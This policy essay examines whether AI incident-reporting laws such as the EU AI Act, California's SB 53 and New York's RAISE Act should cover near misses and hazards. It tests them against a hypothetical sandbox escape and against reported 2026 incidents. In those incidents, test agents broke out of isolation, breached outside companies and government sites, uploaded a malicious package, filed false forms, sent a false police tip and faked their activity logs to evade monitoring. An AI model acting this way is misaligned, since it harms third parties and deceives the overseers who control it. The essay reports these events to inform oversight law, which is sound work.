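# Whether AI reporting laws should require reports of near misses and hazards

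## What can trigger a duty to report

Incident reporting means sending information about accidents, failures and close calls to a body that can learn from it or act on it. Airlines, nuclear plants, hospitals and drug makers have long done this, often because the law requires it, but AI developers are newer to it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews how nine safety-critical industries handle reports. It found that, as of November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI, meaning systems with many different uses, such as large language models. New York has since added its own law, the RAISE Act.

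The most obvious trigger for a report is harm, such as an injury or damage. But a company may also know that an accident nearly happened, that a safeguard has stopped working, or that a model it has just trained can do something dangerous. People disagree about whether the law should require companies to report these before any harm occurs. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents. In a 2025 report for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Dixon and Frase argue that companies should have to report all incidents, whatever their severity, and near misses as well.

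### The parts of a reporting duty

A legal duty to report has five parts: a reporter, a recipient, a trigger, a severity threshold and a clock.

The reporter is usually the company that develops or supplies the AI system. Wei and Heim (2025), in the longer version of the same paper, describe systems in other industries that also take reports from pilots, doctors, customers and ordinary citizens, because different people see different parts of an accident. The recipient is usually a government agency, and it matters a great deal whether that agency can punish the reporter. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a voluntary American reporting hub for AI at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, partly because the institute sets standards but does not enforce them.

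The trigger is the fact or finding that creates a duty to report once a company knows of it. The severity threshold is the level of actual or potential harm below which the company doesn't have to report. A law can set the two independently. It could make any near miss a trigger but set a very high threshold, so that companies report only the near misses that might have killed people. If the trigger were instead actual injury, with no threshold, companies would have to report even a bruise. The threshold is harder to apply when the trigger comes before harm, because someone has to estimate how bad the accident would have been if it had happened.

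The clock is the reporting deadline and the moment from which it runs. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU AI Act gives a company 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. The starting moment is usually clear when damage is visible. But a wrong setting on a server can go unnoticed for months, and it may take another week to understand what it exposed. So a pre-harm trigger (any trigger that a company can meet before harm occurs) needs a rule about which of these moments starts the clock. Wei and Heim suggest a phased duty for severe incidents, in which a company sends a short notice soon after discovery and can amend it later with details and findings.

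### Has an event happened, and has harm happened?

Those two questions sort nearly everything that could serve as a trigger.

| Possible trigger | Meaning | Must an event have happened? | Must harm have happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm event | An event in which injury, damage or another legally listed harm has occurred | Yes | Yes |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not, because of chance or a safeguard | Yes | No |
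| Hazard | A condition that could lead to harm, whether or not any event has yet followed from it | No | No |
| Degraded safety condition | A hazard that consists of the loss or weakening of a required safeguard | No | No |
| Flaw | A hazard that consists of a defect in a model or in the system around it | No | No |
| Dangerous capability | Something a model can do that would enable severe harm if someone misused it or if the model acted on it unprompted | No | No |

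The bottom three rows are all hazards and have the same answers to the two questions, but a company would recognize each one differently. A degraded safety condition presupposes that somebody wrote down the required safeguards beforehand, so the company can check whether each one works. "Flaw" is a much looser term. Longpre and colleagues, whose 2025 definition Wei and Heim quote, count as AI flaws any "conditions in a system that lead to undesirable effects or policy violations", which would include many things that endanger nobody. A dangerous capability may involve no defect at all, because a model can work just as its makers intended and still be able to do something dangerous.

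The table omits one combination: harm without an event that can be dated. A hiring model that is slightly unfair to every applicant might cause such harm. The usual remedy is to use a broader term than "event", which is why some definitions refer to circumstances or a series of events.

Wei and Heim observe that people can detect an event by its effects, or near-effects, whereas a hazard that has led to nothing yet is found only if someone looks for it, through audits, model evaluations or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). If a law requires companies to report hazards, most of the reports of hazards will therefore come from companies that test their systems thoroughly, unless the law also requires the others to test.

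### One failure in four stages

The differences are easier to see in a hypothetical case. A developer is testing an AI agent, a model that can take actions such as running code or opening network connections, in an environment that is supposed to have no internet access.

- (a) An engineer enters a wrong network rule, which leaves the environment open to the internet. No agent has used the opening.
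- (b) An agent finds the opening and tries to reach an outside company's server. The developer's monitoring software cuts the connection.
- (c) On a later attempt the monitor fails to react. The agent gets into the outside company's system, looks around and changes nothing.
- (d) The agent goes back in and deletes the company's customer records.

The first and last stages are fairly easy to classify. Stage (a) is a hazard, more exactly a degraded safety condition, because isolation from the internet was a required safeguard. Stage (d) is a harm event on any sensible definition, though whether the loss is serious enough to report depends on the threshold. The classification of the middle two stages depends on whose definitions one uses, and three sets of definitions matter most.

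### Three ways of drawing the lines

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards by whether harm has occurred. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which followed a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws, defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four kinds of harm: harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is defined the same way, except that it "could plausibly lead" to such harm. Near misses count as hazards. The paper also has separate categories for more severe cases, which are serious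 incidents, disasters and serious hazards, but it gives no probability for "plausibly".

The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI failures, defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played a part. Two years after the archive opened, its editors had a backlog of submissions in which no harm or near harm had yet occurred. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) attributed the backlog to this event-based definition, which they described as "eventy", and put such submissions in a separate category called issues. The archive counts near misses as incidents, while the OECD groups them with hazards.

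*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) also sets a demanding test for near harm. A chain of events must have been one that could readily have produced harm, and an external factor independent of the AI system must have prevented it. A built-in safeguard that works as intended doesn't qualify. For example, if a robot starts to move dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, the episode is near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually isn't.

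Wei and Heim use the finest scale, with four levels of "risk materialization", meaning how close something has come to causing harm. A hazard is a set of conditions or capabilities that enables a system to cause harm. A situation is a hazard exposed to an environment where it could cause harm, such as a model with dangerous capabilities after its public release. The third and fourth levels are near misses and harm events, and only these two count as incidents. Wei and Heim agree with the archive on that point, and they state that their definitions are not consistent with the OECD's.

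Here is how the four stages come out:

| Stage | Perset and Aranda (OECD) | Atherton and McGregor (AI Incident Database) | Wei and Heim |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Opening exists | Hazard | Issue | Hazard, or a situation once a capable agent runs there |
| (b) Attempt fails | Hazard | Probably not near harm | Near miss |
| (c) Entry, no changes | Incident if the intrusion cost the victim money, otherwise hazard | Incident if the intrusion counts as harm, otherwise doubtful | Harm event or near miss, depending on what counts as harm |
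| (d) Damage | Incident | Incident | Harm event |

At stage (b), whether the episode counts as a near miss depends on what blocked the agent. The developer's own monitor stopped it, and since Atherton and McGregor treat tools and workflows as part of an AI system, that monitor looks like a built-in safeguard working as designed. If the outside company's login page had blocked the agent instead, an independent factor would have prevented the harm and the episode could qualify, even though the agent's behavior would have been exactly the same. This limit is reasonable for a public archive of harms, which would otherwise need a record for every safeguard that worked. It suits a safety regulator less well, because a regulator may care a great deal that an agent keeps trying to get out and less about which barrier stopped it. The definition of a near miss in the first table is therefore wider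 and covers harm avoided by chance or by any safeguard.

Stage (c) is harder to classify because people can know every fact and still disagree about whether harm occurred. Under the OECD's wording, it probably did. Perset and Aranda count financial harm, and reputational harm to organizations, as harm to property, and a company that discovers an intruder will almost certainly pay someone to find out what the intruder did. If the agent read personal records, a breach of privacy law may be a second ground. Stage (c) would therefore be an AI incident, and so a harm event. Under a law that lists only death, injury and physical damage, the same intrusion is a near miss because it caused none of these. Wei and Heim ask readers to understand harm broadly and include "systems" among the things that can be harmed, but they don't settle whether an agent has harmed a system that it entered and left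 unchanged.

The archive's editors accept financial loss as harm, so they would very likely record stage (c) as an incident. But an editor who saw no harm in it would have trouble calling it near harm, because the agent had no reason to change anything and no external factor stopped it from doing so. Under a strict reading of the archive's test, a successful break-in could therefore count as neither harm nor near harm, although the guide lets editors depart from its rules where applying them strictly would make a record less accurate.

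Hard cases of this kind seem to be common. In one coded set, the AI Incident Database lists 41 incidents as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear or unknown. Some of that last group may reflect thin press coverage rather than difficulty with the concept. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a procedure for the same problem. The monitor uses language models to sort news stories, and an event first labeled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three news articles point that way. A regulator can't settle a company's legal duties by counting news articles, but a legislature can make both near misses and harm events trigger the duty. The developer at stage (c) then has to report under either reading, provided the intrusion meets the severity threshold. If only harm triggers the duty, the outcome depends on the law's list of harms.

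### What the reports are for

Reports serve three purposes, and each one favors a different trigger.

The most urgent purpose is emergency response. A report serves this purpose only while someone can still prevent or limit harm, so the best trigger is an ongoing danger, whether or not harm has begun. If the outside company received a report at stage (c), it could change its passwords and lock the agent out before stage (d). Responders can do nothing about a wrong network rule that the developer found and fixed last month. Reports for emergency response also need a short deadline, and the first one can contain little detail. Wei and Heim name emergency response as a possible goal but leave it out of their analysis because they say systems built mainly for it need a sharply different design.

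Learning means using reports to prevent the next accident, and it is a reason to include near misses and hazards, mostly because they are far more common than accidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, and another estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harm events. An industry that studies only stage (d) cases would therefore have few to learn from. It is unknown whether the ratio for AI is similar to the one for hospitals, and Wei and Heim make the comparison only conditionally. Learning also depends on candor, and they find a consensus in the research literature that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

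Accountability means holding a company responsible, through penalties or compulsory corrections. Harm events suit it best because there is a victim and the authorities can prove a loss. Mandates in other industries generally require reports of severe harm events, largely for this reason. There is some evidence that such mandates change behavior. Wei and Heim report a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that laws requiring companies to notify state attorneys general of cybersecurity incidents cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly by deterring careless practice. Reports of degraded safety conditions can also serve accountability. If the law required a safeguard, the company broke a rule by letting it lapse, and a regulator can act on that at stage (a).

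These purposes conflict. Wei and Heim find that reporting systems seldom pursue both learning and accountability, because a company that expects a fine will withhold whatever it can. They conclude that a government wanting both may have to build separate systems. In stage (b), for example, if reports go to an agency that can fine the developer, the developer has a strong reason to classify the blocked connection as a monitor working properly, and that classification would be correct under at least one reasonable definition.

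## What current AI laws require to be reported

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 mainly require reports after harm occurs, though each also covers limited cases before harm. New York has since copied California's definition. Two earlier American texts would have required reports of events that only raised the risk of a disaster, but neither took effect in that form.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

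Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes, which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
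- serious harm to property or the environment

The words "leads to" exclude near misses, because the outcome must have happened. "Directly or indirectly" only loosens how closely the AI system must be connected to that outcome. Suppose a diagnostic model misreads a scan and a doctor who relies on it withholds treatment. If the patient dies, the company must report the death even though the doctor made the decision, because the model led to it indirectly. If a second doctor catches the mistake in time, the company doesn't have to report it.

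The item on fundamental rights is a partial exception, because an infringement is a breach of a legal obligation and can be complete before anyone suffers a measurable loss. If a hiring system unlawfully screens out older applicants, the infringement has occurred even if every rejected applicant finds a better job the next day.

Two articles of the Act use this definition. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. They must report as soon as they establish a causal link between their system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than the 2-, 10- or 15-day deadline that applies. Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most powerful ones. Their providers must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay"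 to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, but Article 55 itself sets no deadline in days.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds detail to the Act, and companies can choose to follow it to show that they comply. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the companies that signed the Code's safety chapter, and that the AI Office starts enforcement in August 2026. The Act still applies to a company that hasn't signed if it deploys a model in the EU that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, although the AI Office can exempt models above that threshold and add models below it.

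The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarizes what signatories must do. They must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports include the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and a root cause analysis. Signatories must also look for incidents by following news reports, research papers and incident databases, and by giving users and downstream developers a way to report problems.

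The Code also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Such breaches aren't among the Act's four outcomes, and a theft of weights may not have hurt anyone yet. This is the closest the EU comes to requiring reports about frontier models before harm occurs, although the breach must have succeeded.

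The Code lists near misses among its examples of reasons for a company to reassess its safety framework and to update the report on a model's risks that it has already given the AI Office. The regulator can therefore learn of a near miss from an updated report, if the company decides that the event undermines its earlier conclusions, but the Code doesn't require the company to report the near miss itself.

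### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The duty to report falls on any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. **Weight theft or tampering:** unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of a model's weights, if it results in death or bodily injury.
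2. **Catastrophic harm:** harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. **Loss of control:** loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury.
4. **Deception:** a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

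SB 53's injury condition is poorly suited to weight theft. A developer will usually learn of the theft before any injury occurs. Any injury may come months later, in another country, and be caused by someone who has no reason to reveal where the model came from. A developer could therefore have its most dangerous model stolen and not have to report the theft to the state until it discovers that someone has been hurt.

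Catastrophic harm has the highest threshold. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade its developer's or user's control. On the natural reading, such a risk "materializes" only when casualties or damage exceed those thresholds. But the definition leaves room to argue that an attack that was meant to kill thousands and killed three is harm from the same risk.

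For loss of control the threshold is much lower, since a single injury is enough, but the law never defines "loss of control".

Only the deception item can require a report before harm occurs, and it is narrow. The model has to deceive its own developer, so deceiving a user or an outside company doesn't count. The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to bring out deception, so deception during ordinary work or a test of something else can still qualify. The hardest condition to apply is that the episode must demonstrate a materially higher risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage, and the company that would have to report is the first to judge whether it does.

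A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so the law does not require developers to report an imminent danger that has injured nobody and involved no deception.

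In other ways SB 53 is fairly broad. It covers models that a company uses only internally, and it lets members of the public file reports. Reports are exempt from public records requests, which removes one reason to withhold them. Large developers also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The legislature's findings describe incident reporting as a way for the government to respond if dangerous capabilities emerge in frontier models. That purpose requires reports before harm occurs, but only the deception item in the law's definition of an incident covers such cases.

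### The risk test in earlier bills

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 defined an "artificial intelligence safety incident" as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain kinds of attack or crime, or comparably serious harms. The increase in risk had to result from one of four things: a model acting on its own without a user's request; theft, escape or unauthorized access involving its weights; a critical failure of technical or administrative controls; or unauthorized use of the model to cause or enable critical harm. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident to the Attorney General.

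SB 1047 would have required a report even if nobody was hurt, but only if the event was evidence that severe harm had become more likely. A failed safeguard could have qualified, which would have made the bill one of the few AI bills to cover degraded safety conditions.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, adopted nearly the same list. It defined a "safety incident" as either critical harm or one of four kinds of event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Sidhu and colleagues note that critical harm in that version meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or $1 billion in damage. The amended Act replaces this definition with California's.

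California also narrowed its own bill. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that lawmakers weakened the hacking provision so that it applies only when physical harm occurs, while New York's bill at the time still covered the potential for serious harm. SB 53 keeps a version of this risk test for deception, but legislators removed it for theft, failed controls and unrequested behavior.

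The practical difference shows up in the four-stage example of an AI agent in a test environment that should have had no internet access.

| Stage | EU Act and Code | SB 53 | SB 1047 and New York's first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A wrong setting opens the network | No report | No report | Possibly, as a critical failure of controls |
| (b) Agent tries to get out, monitor stops it | No report | Only if the agent deceived its developer | Possibly, as behavior nobody requested |
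| (c) Agent enters an outside company's system, changes nothing | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Only if the agent deceived its developer | Possibly, on the same ground |
| (d) Agent deletes customer records | Probably | Only if it deceived its developer, or if the loss exceeds $1 billion | Possibly, on the same ground |

Every "possibly" in the table depends on whether the episode demonstrated a higher risk of critical harm, and every mention of deception is subject to SB 53's condition about catastrophic risk. Deleting a company's records, in the last row, is harm by any ordinary standard, yet SB 53 wouldn't normally require a report because it counts property damage only on a catastrophic scale. It would be more accurate to describe California's trigger as bodily injury or catastrophe than as harm.

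### Why lawmakers narrowed the trigger

Officials have said more about why they wanted a light law than about why they chose this trigger. A California Assembly committee analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and describes it as very light-touch, with transparency as its main tool. According to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, Newsom said the law struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the AI industry thrive. His veto of SB 1047 is weak evidence that he objected to requiring reports before harm occurs, since his veto message mainly criticized the bill for selecting models by cost and size instead of by how risky their use was.

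The clearest official statement on what triggers a report under SB 53 came after state officials concluded that a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents hadn't met the threshold. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law isn't meant to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company" reportable. The worry is that a broad trigger could bring in many events that have little to do with catastrophe.

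In New York, the main consideration seems to have been consistency with California's law. Before the governor acted, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, predicted that aligning the two laws would help answer the complaint that a "patchwork" of state rules calls for a federal law to override them. Governor Kathy Hochul made a similar argument when she signed the Act in December 2025, presenting it as a "unified benchmark" with California's. This is a reason to use the same trigger as California, whatever that trigger is, so it doesn't show that New York's legislators thought the risk test was a bad one.

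New York kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, against California's 15 days, according to METR's *Frontier AI Regulations*, which describes the two laws as otherwise quite similar. New York's Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois is the third state in this group, with SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists the Illinois and New York frameworks as inspired by California's SB 53. Illinois's reporting trigger may still differ from California's, as the one in New York's first version did.

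There are better arguments for a harm trigger than these statements suggest. One is that it is clearer. A company generally knows whether someone has died, but two competent engineers can disagree about whether a blocked intrusion "demonstrably" raised the risk of a disaster. If a state can penalize a company for failing to report (up to $1 million under SB 53), the company can fairly ask to know in advance what it has to report.

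Harm is also easier to prove than a near miss. Hospitals, police and insurers record deaths and injuries, so an agency can discover that a company failed to report one. A near miss may be recorded only in the company's own logs.

Requiring reports of near misses and hazards would also add work for companies and the agency. Sidhu and colleagues point out that automated monitoring of AI systems already produces many alerts that people have to sort by hand. If any of these alerts could start a legal deadline, companies would need lawyers as well as engineers to sort them, and a small state office would have to read whatever they sent. When only actual harm triggers a report, the office can investigate every report it gets.

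These arguments are strongest when the harm is sudden, visible and close to the company. They are weaker for frontier models, because the developer has to judge whether its model caused a harm instead of how much risk an event posed. A company may know that someone died in an attack but not whether its stolen model helped to plan it. Sidhu and colleagues also note that developers may be unable to detect incidents whose effects are spread thinly, and have to rely on the people affected to report them. Developers can often see a near miss in their own test environment more easily than harm elsewhere.

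When a reporting requirement seldom applies and companies file no reports, a state can't easily tell whether there were no incidents, whether incidents fell below the threshold, or whether companies broke the law. At a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

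Changing SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which triggers reporting, would probably take a new bill, because the annual review of definitions that the law requires covers only which models and developers count as frontier ones. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that lawmakers had designed SB 53 so that they could update it as threats evolve. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has since called for a stronger SB 53.

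### A federal demand without a federal law

In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created to coordinate federal policy on advanced AI, demanded that AI companies disclose incidents immediately. Federal guidance from the same month introduced the term "control near-miss" for an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an AI agent breaching its operator's controls.

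This definition is broader than anything in the state laws. It depends on how close an agent came to escaping its controls, so nobody has to estimate how many people might have died afterwards. In the example above, the blocked attempt at stage (b) would almost certainly qualify. Stage (a) might too, if the engineer's mistake counts as an event that created a foreseeable risk.

No US federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian newspaper article from November 2026 on how the United States and China might control AI. A bill that would have required such reports has stalled in Congress. The accord that leading AI companies signed with the White House commits them to find and fix safety problems, but it doesn't require them to notify a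 regulator and sets no deadlines. The Super Intelligence Force is developing ways for companies to report breaches and hacks, but it isn't a regulatory agency. A company that ignored its demand might face political consequences, but it would not be breaking a federal reporting law.

Federal guidance could become binding through SB 53 in one way. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will meet its California duty by following the federal standard, after which any failure to meet that standard violates California law. If the October guidance met these conditions and the Office designated it, a control near-miss could become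 reportable under state law for developers that made this declaration. A developer would need some reason to choose the stricter rule, such as the convenience of reporting to one government instead of two.

At the end of November, companies still largely controlled the reporting of AI incidents. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, write that companies decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its controls, while governments demand change. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of the 2026 incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies whose systems AI agents had broken into, and AI developers that chose to disclose them.

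### Near-miss coverage in 24 countries

The broadest comparison so far is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which a group based in Beijing published in November. It assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to August 31, 2026. One indicator is "Risk incident reporting and near-miss sharing mechanisms", and 6 of the countries have what the report calls relatively stable arrangements for it.

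Only one of the indicator's six yes-or-no questions concerns whether reporting explicitly covers near misses, hazardous situations or precursors of major risks, so the scores don't show that the six countries require reports of near misses. A country reaches the second-highest grade, which counts as relatively stable, if it has an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report and a published record of handling an actual AI incident, whether or not reporting covers near misses. A country that doesn't cover them can even reach the top grade if it shares incident information formally and has responded to an incident listed in a public database.

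The report gives only overall results for each indicator, so it doesn't show which countries cover near misses. Under its rules, EU regulations count for France, Germany and Italy, but the AI Act's definition of a serious incident wouldn't qualify them for a "yes" on near misses. State laws can also count toward a national result, so the United States might get some credit for SB 53's deception item, depending on how strictly an assessor reads "explicitly". The October guidance came too late to be included.

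## The AI agent incidents of 2026 as a test of those laws

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing acted on real computer systems belonging to other organizations. Nobody reported a death or an injury, so the incidents fall between a near miss and the kind of harm that SB 53 usually requires before an incident must be reported.

### What happened

The best-documented case is the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security weaknesses, with fewer safeguards than it uses for released products. The agents weren't supposed to have internet access, and some of their tasks may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck found a way out of the test environment, left messages for one another and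 searched other companies' systems for answers. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The Record reports that Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

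OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, according to Fortune (2026). The review found that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside companies. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the connection open (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). In the case that worries Anthropic most, its Mythos 5 model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. SecurityWeek reports that fifteen third parties installed the package and that the model used it to get into a security vendor's systems. A wider search later found a fourth incident.

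Other agents reached government websites. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model whose task was to fill out a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications. Another Anthropic model, while inventing and carrying out sample tasks on random web pages, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. OpenAI's agents breached a Medicare portal run by Services Australia, a government agency.

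Thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems also took over DseWiki, a German site for software developers, and used it as a message board. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026).

| Incident | When it happened | When the company detected it | Notice to those affected or to authorities | Who made it public | Actual harm |
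|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | From July 10 | Alert July 19, link to Hugging Face July 20 | Hugging Face and the European Commission, by July 21 | Hugging Face on July 16, OpenAI on July 21 | Intruders took credentials, some internal data and private code |
| Three companies (Anthropic) | From April | About July 23 | European Commission, before July 30 | Anthropic, July 30 | Unauthorized access; 15 third parties installed a malicious package |
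| DseWiki (OpenAI) | May 11 to July 2 | Unclear | European Commission, date undisclosed | Outside researchers | Unwanted edits to 4,584 pages |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Unclear | Unclear | Australia, 84 days after the breach | OpenAI | Unauthorized access, extent unclear |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | Unclear | US agencies, by October 9 | Anthropic, October | 20 false filings, none processed |
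| False murder tip (Anthropic) | July 18 | September 28 | Philadelphia police, October 7 | Anthropic and the police, October 9 | One false tip, which a spam filter caught |

Some of these dates are more reliable than others. OpenAI published its own timeline of the Hugging Face incident, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* takes the Philadelphia dates from a police statement. The April date comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The July 23 date is inferred from a letter in which the office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, asks whether anyone noticed unusual activity before that day. The weakest figure in the table is the 84 days for Medicare, which comes from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece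 by an executive at a security company.

### Why California didn't require a report

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He did not explain why in the remarks that Mission Local quotes, but most of the reasoning is easy to reconstruct by applying the law's four kinds of critical safety incident to the published facts.

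The incidents would not be reportable as weight theft even if the agents reached a model's weights, because the law also requires a death or bodily injury.

The breach does not qualify under the catastrophic harm item because it came nowhere near the casualties or damage that the law requires. The agents' conduct otherwise fits the definition well, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control.

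OpenAI had lost control of its agents in any ordinary sense of the phrase. But SB 53 requires a report for loss of control only if it causes an injury, and again there was none.

The breach is most likely to be reportable as deception, because that category requires no injury or damage. Mission Local reports that METR, which investigated the breach alongside Redwood Research, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That looks a lot like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring. OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking ability, so the law's exemption for deception tests probably doesn't apply. But if state officials read the exemption as covering anything that happens during an evaluation, the whole breach would be exempt.

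The deception must also demonstrate a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. This comes close to conceding that the incident met the requirement, though a company could reply that the breach only revealed an existing risk.

Snow also spoke 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their detailed reports, so he may not have known about the faked logs. The Office's statement to Mission Local about cybersecurity incidents doesn't address deception. One could reasonably argue that the state got this item wrong, but it had little choice on the other three because of the law's harm requirements.

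### What OpenAI told the EU

On July 31, European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By that account, OpenAI notified the Commission within about two days of the July 19 alert. The officials said more information would follow but didn't describe what the companies had told them. The Commission couldn't yet have fined OpenAI for not reporting its incident, because its enforcement powers began on August 2.

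OpenAI reported incidents less consistently after that. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received an incident report about DseWiki, but its spokesperson wouldn't say when. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the AI Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

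*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report on the Hugging Face incident but may not require one for future incidents. One difficulty is that the Act largely covers products that companies supply to others, and the model mainly responsible was never on the market. *Hugging-Face-Hack* (Stegmüller) reports that in October the AI Office demanded detailed information from both companies about the incidents in their tests. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

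### Wiener's reply and OpenAI's request

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face breach because it gave several grounds for requiring a report. He was running for Congress and had an interest in defending the bill, but its text supports him fairly well. The agents did things nobody had asked for and OpenAI's technical controls failed, which are two of the four causes that SB 1047 listed. The only open question would have been whether the breach demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

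It is less clear that SB 1047 would have produced an earlier report, because that depends on whether what OpenAI's staff saw in May would already have counted as an incident. Counted from July 20, the bill's 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 23, two days after OpenAI told the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, thinks the outside audits that SB 1047 would have required matter more.

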